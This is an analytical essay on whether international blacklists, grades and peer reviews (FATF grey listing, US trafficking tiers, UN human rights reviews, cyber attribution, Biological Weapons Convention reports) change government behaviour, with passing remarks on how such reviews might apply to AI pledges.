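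Suppose a textile company in Nepal, which is on the list, expects $50,000 from a buyer in Germany. The money passes through a correspondent bank, a large bank that handles foreign payments for smaller ones. If the correspondent bank's software marks Nepal as high risk, an employee may have to check the payment by hand, which takes time and costs money. If the correspondent bank earns little from Nepal, it may stop serving Nepalese banks altogether. The textile company and its own bank now have a reason to want better laws against money laundering. Morse said that in many listed countries the banking association raised the alarm and asked the government for stricter rules.

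FATF publicly criticizes countries, and banks impose the financial cost. This system depends on banks' existing legal duty to check their customers. A list of countries with weak AI testing would probably have less effect unless investors or cloud computing companies had a similar duty.

### Do listed countries change their laws faster?

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, studied laws that make it a crime to finance terrorism. Using duration models, she followed each country until it passed such a law, and so compared only countries that still lacked one. She concluded that blacklisting led banks to move resources away from the listed states and significantly increased the number of states with these laws.

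The timing fits. Fewer than 10 countries had these laws in 2001. Many governments passed them after the attacks of 11 September, but the laws often had large gaps, and only about 20 countries had strong ones by 2009. FATF issued the first list of the current kind in February 2010. About six years later, more than 100 countries had strong laws.

The attacks can't easily explain a surge that began nine years later. But countries on the grey list have, by definition, promised FATF to fix their failings, so some of them would probably have passed a law anyway, though some may have promised only because they feared the black list. Countries that FATF never listed may also have acted to stay off the list, an effect that a comparison of listed and unlisted countries would miss.

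The financial motive is hard to isolate in Morse's cases. Foreign bank lending to the Philippines changed little when the country joined the grey list, then dropped sharply after FATF threatened a harsher listing. Companies that handle money sent home by Filipinos abroad lobbied for reform. Lending to Turkey also fell, but Turkey was a member of FATF, which threatened to suspend it, so its government may have feared exclusion from the group as much as the loss of loans.

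### How much money a listed country loses

Morse's estimates imply that listing reduced cross-border bank lending by about 14 percent. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned whether the lists work through financial markets. In a 2024 version of their study, they showed that missing data had left only 10 of 47 countries in Morse's model. When they added the others, the estimated fall in lending shrank to less than 3 percent and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no systematic fall in portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

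They also used a newer method that better handles countries joining the list at different times. Its estimate is too imprecise to rule out Morse's figure, because it is compatible with anything from a 35 percent fall in lending to a 26 percent rise.

Other researchers have found substantial losses. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, reported a large fall in capital inflows. Lagarda and Verastegui studied 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list, and estimated that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. Inflows also dropped suddenly when FATF published its decision, which a slow economic decline would not explain.

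Their estimates for bank transfers become statistically significant only after they allow for factors such as American interest rates. They also measured only formal channels, so if people switched to informal money transfers or cryptocurrency, the country lost less than they estimated. Still, they cite a study by Collin and colleagues of payment messages between banks, which found a similar pattern. Listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments, while the number they sent did not consistently change. Some loss of incoming money therefore seems likely, though its size is very uncertain.

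Case-Ruchala and Nance also interviewed people who help banks check their clients. Banks consult dozens of lists and buy detailed information about individual customers, so they learn little from a list of whole countries. A group of large global banks has a standard questionnaire for assessing other banks, and none of its 107 questions is about the FATF lists. Case-Ruchala and Nance conclude that governments comply partly because they believe listing is ruinous, whether or not it is. The political scientist Sharman quotes an official who compared the prospect of blacklisting to "a gun to the head". This fear can lead governments to pass real laws, but it may fade if enough countries leave the list unharmed.

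### American grades for fighting human trafficking

The US State Department has published its Trafficking in Persons Report every year since 2001. It grades governments on their efforts to stop trafficking, not on how much trafficking takes place (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul Statement on 2024 Trafficking in Persons Report*, 2024). Tier 1 is the best grade and Tier 3 the worst. In 2004 the department added a watch list between Tier 2 and Tier 3.

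In *Politics by Number*, Kelley and Simmons (2015) tested whether these grades led governments to criminalise all forms of human trafficking, using data from 2000 to 2011. The first report covered only 79 countries, so they could compare those countries with the ones left out. They estimated how likely a country without a full law was to pass one in a given year, controlling for civil liberties, the share of women in parliament, laws in neighbouring countries and ratification of the UN's trafficking treaty.

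| Grade | Likelihood of passing a law in a given year, compared with a country outside the report |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times (weak evidence) |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

If a country outside the report had a 2 percent chance of passing a law each year (an invented figure), its chance over five years would be about 10 percent, compared with about 39 percent for a country on the watch list.

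The comparison with countries outside the report is probably the least reliable part of the study. For years the United States left out countries where it knew of fewer than about 100 cases, and those countries had less need for a law. It is more telling that countries on the watch list were 2.6 to 2.8 times as likely to act as countries in Tier 2, and that a country's first fall to the watch list or below doubled its chance of passing a law by the third year. Countries with bad grades tended to be more corrupt and less free, so they were not obvious candidates for reform. Kelley and Simmons acknowledge that their statistics cannot definitively prove causation.

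### Was it the threat to aid?

Since 2004 a bad grade has put American aid at risk, but the United States has rarely withheld any, because it often grants waivers and some of the countries were already under sanctions. Kelley and Simmons found that countries in the report were more likely to pass a law even if they received no American aid. The amount of aid by itself made little difference to whether a country passed a law, and governments that passed one did not get more aid afterwards. The report may have had a somewhat stronger effect on countries that received more aid, but this result fell just short of statistical significance.

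This suggests that much of the effect came from reputation. But governments may also have been responding to American power, since a country that receives no aid may still want military protection or visas for its citizens.

Some officials cared about their country's rank. In a 2008 press release, Pakistan's Interior Ministry called the country's place on the watch list "a cause of concern". It credited the minister with getting the country upgraded, which it said had "improved the stature of Pakistan before the world". In Honduras, the newspaper El Heraldo responded to the country's Tier 2 grade in 2004 by urging the government to do better, both because Honduras might lose American cooperation and because it had a "legal and moral obligation". Kelley and Simmons cite the article from a US diplomatic cable.

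Kelley's *Scorecard Diplomacy* later developed the argument that the United States can use governments' anxiety about their grades to change their policies. Diplomatic cables are good evidence that officials discussed the grades, but weaker evidence of why they cared. A minister talking to an American diplomat has reason to sound concerned, and the diplomat has reason to report that the pressure is working.

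The report may now be losing some of its authority. A State Department official told Congress in July 2025 that the office that writes it had lost 71 percent of its staff, according to The Spokesman-Review. PACT's *Inside the 2025 TIP Report* (2025) notes that the 2025 report came out three months late and without the usual launch, though its rankings were broadly in line with earlier years. Foreign governments may take a ranking less seriously if they doubt that anyone examined their record closely.

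### Lenders and donors after a UN condemnation

Criticism can also cost a government money even when the critics control none. In *The Cost of Shame*, Lebovic and Voeten (2009) studied how aid changed after the UN Human Rights Commission passed resolutions condemning governments. Multilateral lenders, especially the World Bank, committed much less to the condemned governments, but total aid from individual donor countries did not fall.

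Lebovic and Voeten argue that donor governments often have little incentive to punish abuses themselves. A donor that wants a military base in a country, for example, may keep sending aid whatever the UN says. The World Bank faces restrictions on judging a borrower's politics, and a UN resolution gave it information and "political cover" for lending less. It is hard to be sure that the resolution mattered more than the abuses behind it, since the Bank could also learn about those from newspapers. The finding is also about whether governments were punished, and a government that loses a loan may go on torturing prisoners.

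Donors seem to have reacted similarly to criticism from the newer Human Rights Council. *UN Human Rights Shaming and Foreign Aid Allocation* (2021) found that after the Council shamed a country, donors sent more of their aid through NGOs, especially if the media covered the criticism. They did not reduce the aid they gave directly to the government.

### Laws that governments do not enforce

Nearly every country now has a strong law against financing terrorism, according to Morse. But in 2025 FATF found that almost 70 percent of the jurisdictions it had assessed had major or structural deficiencies in prosecuting terrorist financing, as reported in Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*.

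There is also little evidence that the whole system catches much dirty money. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite estimates that authorities intercept and confiscate between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of illicit funds. They caution that these figures leave out crimes that the rules deter, which are hard to count. FATF's new round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, puts more weight on whether a country's controls work in practice. This should make it harder for a country to get a good rating just by passing laws.

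### Who bears the cost

Financial pressure often hurts people who had no part in the government's failings. Just Security reports that grey-listing often leads banks and donors such as the World Bank to treat a whole country as high risk, and sometimes to suddenly slow or stop payments. Morse said that sending money home to the Philippines became much more expensive while the country was on the grey list.

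Reform does not fully undo the damage either. Lagarda and Verastegui found that countries recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the lost flows after FATF delisted them, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. This is unfair to governments that did what FATF asked, and it gives other governments less reason to do the same.

Some critics think the lists spare the powerful. Afronomicslaw's *Grey-Listing, Global Anti-Money Laundering Regulation and the Classic Divide* points out that FATF has not listed Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg or Japan, which are among the world's leading providers of financial secrecy. It also argues that Canada deserved a harsher assessment after studies revealed widespread money laundering in British Columbia.

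FATF does sometimes list richer countries and its own members. Greece and Turkey have been on the list, and Monaco is on it now. But the more important the country, the stronger the political resistance to listing it. In 2019 the European Commission proposed its own list of countries with weak controls, which included Saudi Arabia and four US territories. The EU's member governments rejected it.

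### Which countries financial pressure can reach

The financial link gives banks and exporters a reason to demand reforms they would otherwise ignore or oppose. It therefore works best where these companies depend on foreign money and the government listens to them. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital.

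A country that is already isolated has much less to lose from a bad rating. Iran has been on the black list for years. It reported to FATF three times in 2024 and again in August 2025, without any material change. Russia, China and Iran were still in Tier 3 of the trafficking report in 2024.

Countries at the centre of the financial system are also hard to pressure, because other countries' banks can't easily avoid dealing with them. A Kenyan bank could hardly stop using banks in New York because FATF had criticised the United States. The United States also grades itself in the trafficking report.

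## When criticism provokes defiance

Criticism can fail even when it costs a country money, and it can also cause backlash, meaning defiance or worse conduct. Experiments show that foreign criticism can make some citizens more loyal to their government, but the evidence that it makes governments more abusive is much weaker.

### Ignoring, defying and behaving worse

A government that does not comply with criticism may carry on as before, reject the criticism in public, or behave worse because of it. Sani Abacha, Nigeria's military ruler in the mid-1990s, seems to have done all three, judging by the account in Hafner-Burton (2008), *Sticks and Stones*. In 1995, despite American and European pressure, he hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight others who had campaigned against oil companies' damage to the Niger Delta. He also issued a video and a book, "Not in Our Character", which blamed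 Nigeria's bad image on people serving foreign propaganda. Meanwhile, political violence by the security forces got worse.

Defiance does the most harm when a state behaves worse after being criticised, but that is also when it is hardest to show that the criticism was the cause. When Nigerian forces shot demonstrators in 1998, The Economist thought that television coverage of protests in Indonesia had encouraged Nigerians to protest. If so, the government was reacting to the crowds, and foreign condemnation of Abacha may have had little to do with the shootings.

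Verbal defiance can limit the damage criticism does to a government's reputation abroad. One common reply is whataboutism, which accuses the critic of similar faults. In survey experiments, Chow and Levin found that this reply reduced Americans' approval of the US position and their support for punishing the other country. *Does defiance work?* reports that Americans became more supportive of Japan, a US ally, when it rejected criticism of its human rights record.

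### Why resisting outsiders can pay

Leaders can gain support at home by resisting foreign criticism. Rochelle Terman told UChicago News that people usually resent foreigners telling them what to do, so a leader who resists becomes more popular and one who gives in loses legitimacy. In 2014 Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, signed the Anti-Homosexuality Act after the United States threatened sanctions. Keen (2025), in a review of Terman's *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, repeats a Ugandan journalist's view that President Obama's public threat was "the very reason that he chose to go ahead and sign the bill". But parliament had already passed the bill, so it had plenty of domestic support.

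Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, uses psychology to explain why ordinary citizens get angry too. Psychologists distinguish guilt about something a person did from shame about what kind of person they are. People who feel guilty can put things right, but those who feel shamed may think there is nothing they can fix and turn on the accuser instead. People also base some of their self-respect on their group's standing, so they may take criticism of their country personally.

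Critics often can't avoid provoking defiance by aiming only at the government. In March 2019, Snyder read the ten latest reports from the campaign group Human Rights Watch and judged that six to eight tried to shame the government. In all ten, the abuse reflected widespread public attitudes, such as neglect of disabled people. Citizens who share those attitudes may feel the report is about them.

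One of Snyder's examples is British churches' campaign against female genital cutting in Kenya in the 1920s and 1930s. In one area the clergy discussed the practice with their parishioners, and by the end of the century the rate of cutting had fallen to 35 percent. In another, where the clergy shamed and excommunicated people, the rate was still around 60 percent. That fits the theory, but the two areas could have differed in many other ways over some 70 years.

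Snyder's explanation of anger is more convincing for crowds than for government ministries. He acknowledges that it is hard to tell emotion from calculation in official reactions. When a government publishes an indignant reply, its officials may be offended, or its press office may have decided that indignation would be well received.

Finally, a government under pressure can switch to abuses that critics are less likely to notice. Hafner-Burton argues that some leaders make easy, visible reforms and then use violence to offset them. Abacha's government, for example, held local elections while terrorising people to keep them away from the polls. A reviewer who checked only whether an election took place would have recorded progress.

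### What governments did after the criticism

Hafner-Burton tested these ideas on 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. For each year, she recorded whether Amnesty International, two Western news magazines and the UN Human Rights Commission had each criticized a country. She then looked at abuses the following year, allowing for earlier abuses, income, population, war and type of government.

Governments often improved political rights after criticism, for instance by holding elections or passing laws that let more parties compete. But they rarely reduced killings, torture or disappearances, and some of these abuses increased. Democracies did no better than other countries. The pattern was still visible five years later.

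The changes were small. Each additional kind of critic was associated with a 0.047-point rise in torture on a scale from 0 to 2, so a country criticised by all three would score about 0.14 points higher than a similar country criticised by none. The improvement in political rights was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but it was marginally significant once Hafner-Burton adjusted for the political reasons critics pick some countries over others.

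Violence can also continue after criticism without any backlash. Olusegun Obasanjo, who became Nigeria's elected president after Abacha's death, opened investigations into past abuses and began to restructure the police. Within a few months almost 1,000 people had died, mainly in ethnic and local fighting that the government could not stop. Hafner-Burton's statistics can't distinguish a government like this from one that uses violence deliberately.

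She also warns that causation is hard to establish, and that the criticised countries might have been even more violent without the criticism. Her violence scores came from the US State Department's annual reports, so part of the increase may reflect the stricter monitoring that Fariss described.

Studies of mass killing are more encouraging. *J'Accuse!* (Krain 2012) examined genocides and politicides (mass killings of political opponents) under way between 1976 and 2008, and found that shaming by Amnesty, the Western media and the UN Commission made the killing less severe. Later research, summarised in Peace Science Digest, found that shaming helped only in politicides. In a typical example, a single Amnesty report raised the chance that the killing would become less severe from 63 to 66.5 percent. This gain is small, but it could save many lives.

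These results do not necessarily contradict Hafner-Burton's. Krain asked whether killing eased once it had reached an extreme level, while most countries in Hafner-Burton's data had no mass killing. Leaders also probably have more control over an organised campaign of killing than over what happens in every police station, so pressure on them may do more to curb such a campaign.

Differences in statistical methods also explain some of the disagreement. In *Human Rights "Naming & Shaming" and Civil War Violence*, Ruggeri and Burgoon (2012) found that UN criticism seemed to reduce violence in civil wars, but some results changed direction when they used a different method to separate cause from effect. They concluded that annual data are too coarse. If a massacre and a UN resolution happen in the same year, for example, the annual totals don't show which came first. The US Holocaust Memorial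 Museum's research review, *Naming and shaming*, also reports mixed findings on whether shaming helps prevent mass atrocities.

### Experiments on citizens

Experiments can show more clearly what criticism does to public opinion. Gruffydd-Jones's *Citizens and Condemnation* (2018) surveyed 1,200 Chinese internet users in February 2016. Some read that a spokeswoman had criticised the state of women's rights in China and said the government must improve them. She represented the United States for half of these readers and the African Union for the other half. A control group read nothing.

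| | Agreement that women's rights in China are not good enough | Willingness to sign a petition to improve them |
|---|---|---|
| American criticism, compared with no criticism | 6.6 percentage points lower | 7.7 points lower |
| African Union criticism, compared with no criticism | No effect | Not reported here |

The American criticism had a stronger effect on people with more national pride. At the end of the survey, everyone who had read the criticism also read that the spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government and not the Chinese people. When they answered the question about women's rights again, the backlash had disappeared. This suggests they had been defending their country rather than the Communist Party. But no group answered a second time without reading the extra sentence, so the backlash may have worn off on its own.

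China's government can also choose which criticism most citizens hear. Gruffydd-Jones collected 1,337 instances of foreign pressure on China over human rights between 1979 and 2011, and found 228 of them in the People's Daily, the party's newspaper. The paper was about twice as likely to report American criticism as criticism from other Western sources, and it hardly ever reported non-Western criticism. In 2009, for example, it did not report that Turkish ministers had used the word "genocide" after violence in Xinjiang. It reported far more American criticism in the four weeks after a clash with the United States, but it almost never reported criticism that described a specific abuse.

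In a 2026 study, Gruffydd-Jones asked 1,163 Chinese internet users which of three articles they wanted to read. Only 397 chose the one about American criticism of China's early response to COVID-19, and they tended to be less nationalist. Gruffydd-Jones then randomly assigned everyone to read either that article or one about monster films. Among people who had not chosen the criticism, reading it raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 percentage points and belief that China is democratic by 5.2 points. It had almost no effect on people who had chosen it.

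Even the backlash was mixed. The criticism did not improve anyone's opinion of how the government had handled COVID-19, and the reluctant readers became more willing to support an independent inquiry. They may have expected an inquiry to clear their government, but a campaigner who wanted one would still have welcomed their support.

Criticism can provoke backlash in the United States as well as in China. In survey experiments for *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), Terman found that the Americans she surveyed largely supported international human rights criticism unless it was about their own country. Criticism of the United States made them less willing to mobilise for human rights, as Keen reports. Yet Tingley and Tomz found that foreign criticism over the Paris Agreement increased Americans' support for complying with it. Perhaps people feel less insulted by criticism of their country's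 emissions than by criticism of how it treats people.

### Does the relationship decide the outcome?

In the book, Terman extends the argument she and Voeten made about allies in UN reviews from what governments accept to what they do. An ally's criticism should improve conduct because the target wants to keep the partnership. Rivals tend to be more inflammatory, so the target can easily dismiss their criticism as an attack.

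A rival that criticises a state may even benefit if the state refuses to change. According to Aloisi's (2024) review of Terman's *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, Terman thinks some governments criticise others to stigmatise them. If the target then defends the abuse, it looks worse, and the critic has a reason to continue. Terman's main example is Iran, which sentenced Sakineh Mohammadi Ashtiani to death by stoning for adultery. She concludes that the worldwide condemnation led Iranian officials to defend stoning as essential to their religious authenticity and political autonomy.

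The best example of an ally's influence is less convincing, because it depends partly on a claim that nobody can test. The United States was slow to criticise Saudi Arabia over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. Terman suggests that the Saudis released some political prisoners in response to its eventual criticism, and would have done more if the Biden administration had kept up the pressure instead of recognising the crown prince's immunity.

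Uganda also fits the theory poorly, since it defied donors it depended on. Terman would probably answer that Ugandans saw the pressure as neocolonial. That makes sense, but it means a shared history can matter more than material ties.

The reviews are mostly favourable. Keen agrees that shaming a rival often backfires, but worries about how governments will apply Terman's preference for engaging abusive adversaries over isolating them. In Sri Lanka in 2008 and 2009, Keen saw engagement turn into complicity when foreign governments missed chances to object to attacks on civilians. Keen also found that reluctance to speak out did great damage during Sudan's famine in the late 1980s, and that public exposure eventually helped to end it.

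Conley Tyler (2026) adds in *The shamer's dilemma* that a government may need to condemn genocide to reaffirm the norm, even when it expects no change. The same reasoning applies to any agreement meant to outlast a single violation. If the other parties keep quiet because the violator won't listen, they may conclude that the rule no longer matters.

### How common is backlash?

Vivid cases such as Uganda's are a poor guide to how often backlash happens, because people remember them for the backlash. A fair estimate would start with a list of criticisms, chosen without knowing the results, and record what each government did next. The list of foreign pressure on China is a good start, but it records newspaper coverage rather than what the government did.

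The broader evidence suggests that criticism does not usually make states behave worse. Schmidt's lottery study found no overall change in respect for human rights in the years when the UN reviewed a country, although a review is gentler than a public denunciation. Earlier cross-national studies, cited by Gruffydd-Jones in the 2018 article, found that foreign shaming made citizens view their government's human rights record less favorably the following year.

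Experiments may exaggerate the problem because every participant has to read the criticism. In the COVID-19 study, about two-thirds of respondents would have avoided it. Average satisfaction with the central government would have risen by about 2 points if all respondents had read the criticism, but would hardly have changed if only those who wanted to read it had done so. Many of the experiments that found backlash also took place in countries such as China and Israel, whose governments often present foreign criticism as an attack on the nation.

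Governments probably ignore criticism more often than they retaliate for it, and angry replies are common between rivals. But annual data would miss many smaller reprisals, which might never affect a country's score. In 2002, for example, a Nigerian court sentenced Amina Lawal to death by stoning for adultery, and an international campaign on her behalf spread false information about the case. Local human rights groups suffered retaliation and asked the campaigners to stop, according to Aloisi's summary of Terman.

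### Designing reviews to lower the risk

Researchers have suggested several ways to make backlash less likely, and most of them have a cost.

| Design | Why it might help | What it might cost |
|---|---|---|
| Let neutral states or bodies lead the criticism | Citizens are less likely to see a hostile attack | Neutral critics may have little influence |
| Criticise specific acts and name the leaders responsible | It is harder to present as an insult to the nation | Reviewers need better evidence |
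| Compare a state with its own past | It avoids humiliating comparisons with rivals | It removes competition between states |
| Present standards as technical advice | The government can accept help without admitting guilt | It can take the help and ignore the standard |
| Avoid publicity in the target country | Fewer people who would react defensively hear about it | Local campaigners lose a useful weapon |

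Gruffydd-Jones proposes that neutral critics target specific abuses and named leaders, and suggests in the later study that campaigners should sometimes avoid publicity. Snyder recommends comparing a state with its own past and offering technical advice. Snyder also wants critics to be insiders or respected outsiders who condemn the deed and not the culture. Conley Tyler suggests using milder wording, asking the target's partners to apply the pressure, and having an independent body monitor friends and adversaries alike.

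Researchers have tested few of these ideas directly. The African Union's criticism did not provoke a backlash in China, but it did not make people more concerned about women's rights either. Avoiding publicity is riskier still, because the UN treaty bodies seem to achieve most when campaigners, journalists and opposition politicians use their findings. Avoiding publicity may suit a country where state media control what most people hear, but in a democracy it would probably do more harm than good.

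Reviewing every country in turn should also help, since a government can't easily claim that its enemies have singled it out. But a rival can still ask the harshest question. If China took part in a review of AI pledges, its state media could report the American questions and leave out the same questions from other countries.

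## Great powers and national security under review

Powerful governments can avoid or dilute criticism as well as reject it. The United States did not attend its last two scheduled sessions under the Universal Periodic Review, while China attends and can count on many friendly speakers. Governments also hide much of the information reviewers would need on security matters. Great powers do sometimes make concessions after public criticism, but in the best-known cases they also faced sanctions, boycotts or some other penalty.

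### The empty American seat

The first Trump administration left the Human Rights Council but still let other governments review the United States. The second stopped contributing to other countries' reviews on the day it took office, according to C-Fam's *U.S. Disengages from UN Human Rights System*. It also did not submit its own national report, which was due on 4 August 2025.

The United States did not attend its review by the UN Human Rights Council on 7 November 2025. After the Council's president, Jürg Lauber, checked that no American delegation was in the room, the Council adopted a decision on "non-cooperation" without a vote. The United Nations' recording, *Organizational meeting on a decision on non-cooperation of a State under review* (2025), shows that the meeting took less than ten minutes. The decision called on the United States to cooperate again, asked Lauber to keep urging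 it to do so, and moved the review to November 2026. The Council also said it would consider "any appropriate action" if the absence continued, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Skips UN Periodic Rights Review* (2025).

On 10 November 2026 the United States again sent nobody, and the Council postponed the review until January, according to the Associated Press article *UN body agrees to postpone review of US rights record after Trump* (2026).

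American officials have given several reasons for refusing to take part in the UN's human rights review. In 2025 the US mission in Geneva said the UN let known violators "shield themselves from scrutiny" and was biased against Israel (Bernama's *US Refuses To Take Part In UN Review Of Its Human Rights*). A year later the State Department told the Associated Press, "we give no credibility to the agency". Officials also said that taking part would imply support for the Human Rights Council, according to CNA's *US skips UN human rights review, drawing criticism* (2026).

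The complaint about bias has some basis, since governments do shame selectively. But it is a weak reason to avoid this review, which covers every country in turn, and the first Trump administration left the Council but still attended the review. Cuba's delegate offered a simpler explanation, that the US government was "afraid of the result" (NDTV's *US Fails To Appear For Its Mandatory UN Human Rights Review*), though the US absence could reflect either fear or an objection to bias.

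The Council has few ways to respond. Campaigners wanted it to hold the review anyway, but UN insiders feared that this would encourage other governments to stay away, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Skips U.N. Human Rights Review for Second Straight Year* (2026). In a partial precedent from March 2014, the Council considered the outcome of Israel's review without its delegation, which a strike had kept away, and had a letter from the government read out (UN Geneva (2014)). But Israel had already attended the questioning. The American Civil Liberties Union has asked the UN human rights chief to report on the United States early next year, which wouldn't need American consent.

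It is still unclear whether other governments will follow the United States. Nicaragua attended its dialogue but not the adoption of its report, and the Council has postponed that adoption three times, according to ISHR's *Human Rights Council must urgently address persistent non-cooperation with the UPR* (2026). Nicaragua stopped cooperating before the United States was absent, so it can't have been copying that absence. The repeated postponements for such a small country also suggest that the Council lacks penalties for any state, superpower or not.

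### Why Israel came back

Israel broke off contact with the Council in March 2012 and missed its review on 29 January 2013. The Council reacted much as it did to the United States. It expressed regret, set a new date, and told its president to "take all appropriate steps and measures" to bring Israel back, wording it repeated almost unchanged in 2025. Israel returned nine months after the missed review, so something other than the Council's decision must explain the difference between the two cases.

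Israel gave way partly because of who applied the pressure. Its Western allies, Germany in particular, wanted it to attend, according to BICOM, a British group that promotes understanding of Israel. At a Council meeting in June 2013, the United States representative was also among those who said Israel must cooperate, as The Jewish Press complained at the time. Prime Minister Netanyahu agreed with less than 48 hours to go, according to Lazaroff's *Israel agrees to return to UN Human Rights Council*.

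Israel also gained admission to a regional group in return for taking part. It had long been shut out of these groups, through which states organise themselves in Geneva. European governments agreed to admit it to the Western group if it returned to the review, according to The Forward's *Israel May Join European Group of U.N. Human Rights Council*, and it joined on 1 January 2014. Israel's ambassador gave a more principled reason, that his government respected the review as a universal mechanism (Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Israel's Universal Periodic Review at the UN Human Rights Council* (2013)). That may be true, but Israel had stayed away from its scheduled review in January 2013.

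This was a success for attendance, the lowest rung of the ladder. At the session, Israel supported none of the recommendations and promised to examine most of them. *Occupation and Democracy* (EAFORD, 2013) called this a common way of turning recommendations down, but that judgment was early, since governments normally take some months to answer.

Little of this would work on the United States. It already has a place among the Western states, and no ally has as much influence over it as it had over Israel. The EU's envoy said in November that the EU "regrets" the US absence, but nobody seems to have offered the United States a reward for returning or set a penalty for staying away. Its partners also responded mostly with expressions of concern when it left the Paris climate reviews and when it paused its bribery enforcement for four months.

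### China's review in 2024

China has attended all four of its reviews. At the most recent one, on 23 January 2024, about 160 governments had 45 seconds each to speak. The day before, Reuters reported that Chinese diplomats had been asking non-Western governments to praise China's record.

Friendly speakers help the government under review even if nobody believes them, because the rules fix the total speaking time and every extra speaker shortens everyone else's turn. In 45 seconds, a critic can do little more than read out a list of demands. If only 80 governments had spoken, each could have had about a minute and a half, enough to describe a case and ask about it.

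China received 428 recommendations. It accepted 290, partly accepted 8, noted 32 and rejected 98, including calls to act on the UN's findings about Xinjiang, the region where it has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Its acceptance rate was 68 percent, down from 82 percent at its 2018 review. The rate depends as much on which states made the recommendations as on China, since friendly states tend to make recommendations that are easy to accept.

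China has also kept its own citizens out of the process. In September 2013 police stopped the activist Cao Shunli at Beijing airport as she left for human rights training in Geneva. She had campaigned for citizens to have a say in China's national report. She fell seriously ill in detention and died in March 2014. When campaigners tried to hold a moment of silence for her during the adoption of China's report, the Chinese delegation objected and prevented it.

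The Council's ordinary debates are easier to block than the review because they need majority support. On 31 August 2022 the UN human rights office reported that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims might amount to crimes against humanity. Western governments then asked the Council to debate the report. On 6 October it refused, by 19 votes to 17 with 11 abstentions. Indonesia, Pakistan and Qatar, all with Muslim majorities, voted against. Some of the 19 depended on Chinese loans or trade, and some object on principle to singling out individual countries. It's impossible to tell from the vote how much each motive mattered. But reviewing every country by rota is valuable because China, which could defeat a motion about Xinjiang, couldn't stop other governments from raising the subject at its review 15 months later.

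Leaving a review and shaping it from inside do different kinds of damage. The United States has answered no questions, and campaigners have no new recommendations to quote. Its absence is also conspicuous, and Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, quickly publicised it in *U.S. skips UN human rights review for second time* (2026). China's method attracts less attention. It leaves an official record full of praise, which a careless reader could mistake for a good result. But the record also contains 98 written refusals, and a later reviewer can ask about each one. For anyone trying to hold a government to account, a review with a packed speakers' list is probably more useful than one the government skips, provided that someone reads past the praise.

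### Blaming states for cyber operations

Human rights reviewers know roughly what they are looking for, but in security the first task is often to show who was responsible. In public attribution, a government names and shames another state for a cyber operation without a review. The accuser usually keeps some of its evidence secret to protect its sources, and the accused usually denies the accusation.

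The most discussed success is an understanding between the United States and China. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies such as US Steel and Westinghouse. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on hackers, and by late August officials were telling reporters they might use it against Chinese companies before President Xi's state visit. Xi sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets to help its companies. The understanding did not cover spying for the state's own purposes.

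The security company FireEye studied 262 intrusions by groups it believed to be based in China, and counted more than 60 in February 2013 but fewer than 10 in May 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, over a year before the understanding. It could have been a response to the criminal charges, which came just before it. FireEye also pointed to Xi's campaign against corruption and his reorganisation of the military, both of which would have disrupted officers who hacked for private profit.

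Another company, CrowdStrike, reported attempts on American technology and pharmaceutical firms starting the day after the announcement. A few attempts don't refute a general decline, and hackers may take time to receive new orders. A more serious problem is that both companies could count only what they detected, and much of the hacking was passing from the army to China's civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were better at hiding. Detected theft can therefore fall because there is less theft or because hackers hide it better. Similarly, recorded torture can rise because there is more torture or because monitoring has improved.

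By November 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency had said publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The two countries were by then in a trade war, so China had less to gain from keeping it. The record is disputed, but I think most of what is known fits a real reduction that lasted two or three years, with the threat of sanctions as one of its causes.

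Larger groups of accusers have not obviously done better. In July 2021 the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and NATO all criticised China over a mass intrusion into Microsoft's email servers. Three years later, investigators found Chinese hackers inside American telephone networks. In February 2018 several governments blamed Russia's military for NotPetya, a destructive program that had spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. Russia denied it, and by 2020 its intelligence services were behind another very large intrusion, this time through the software company SolarWinds. Attribution can still warn potential victims and help prepare for sanctions, but there is much less evidence that it deters the state it names.

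### Reports and visits under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks, and they later added past weapons programmes. Nobody checks whether the reports are true, and a government that sends none faces no penalty.

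For decades, fewer than half of the members reported in a typical year. The share reached about half in 2021, when about 90 of the 183 members sent a report, and has risen somewhat since. Many governments let only other members read their reports, so outside scientists can't compare the reports with their own knowledge.

Sending a report is also weak evidence that a state is complying. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange from its first year, 1987, while secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992, after defectors had described it to Western governments.

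Some members have gone further and invited others to visit. France held the first peer review exercise in Paris in December 2013, with experts from nine countries, including China and the United States. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg followed in 2015, and Morocco in 2017. These exercises can spread good practice in laboratory safety, but hosts volunteer and decide what visitors see, so a government with something to hide would either not take part or keep visitors away from it.

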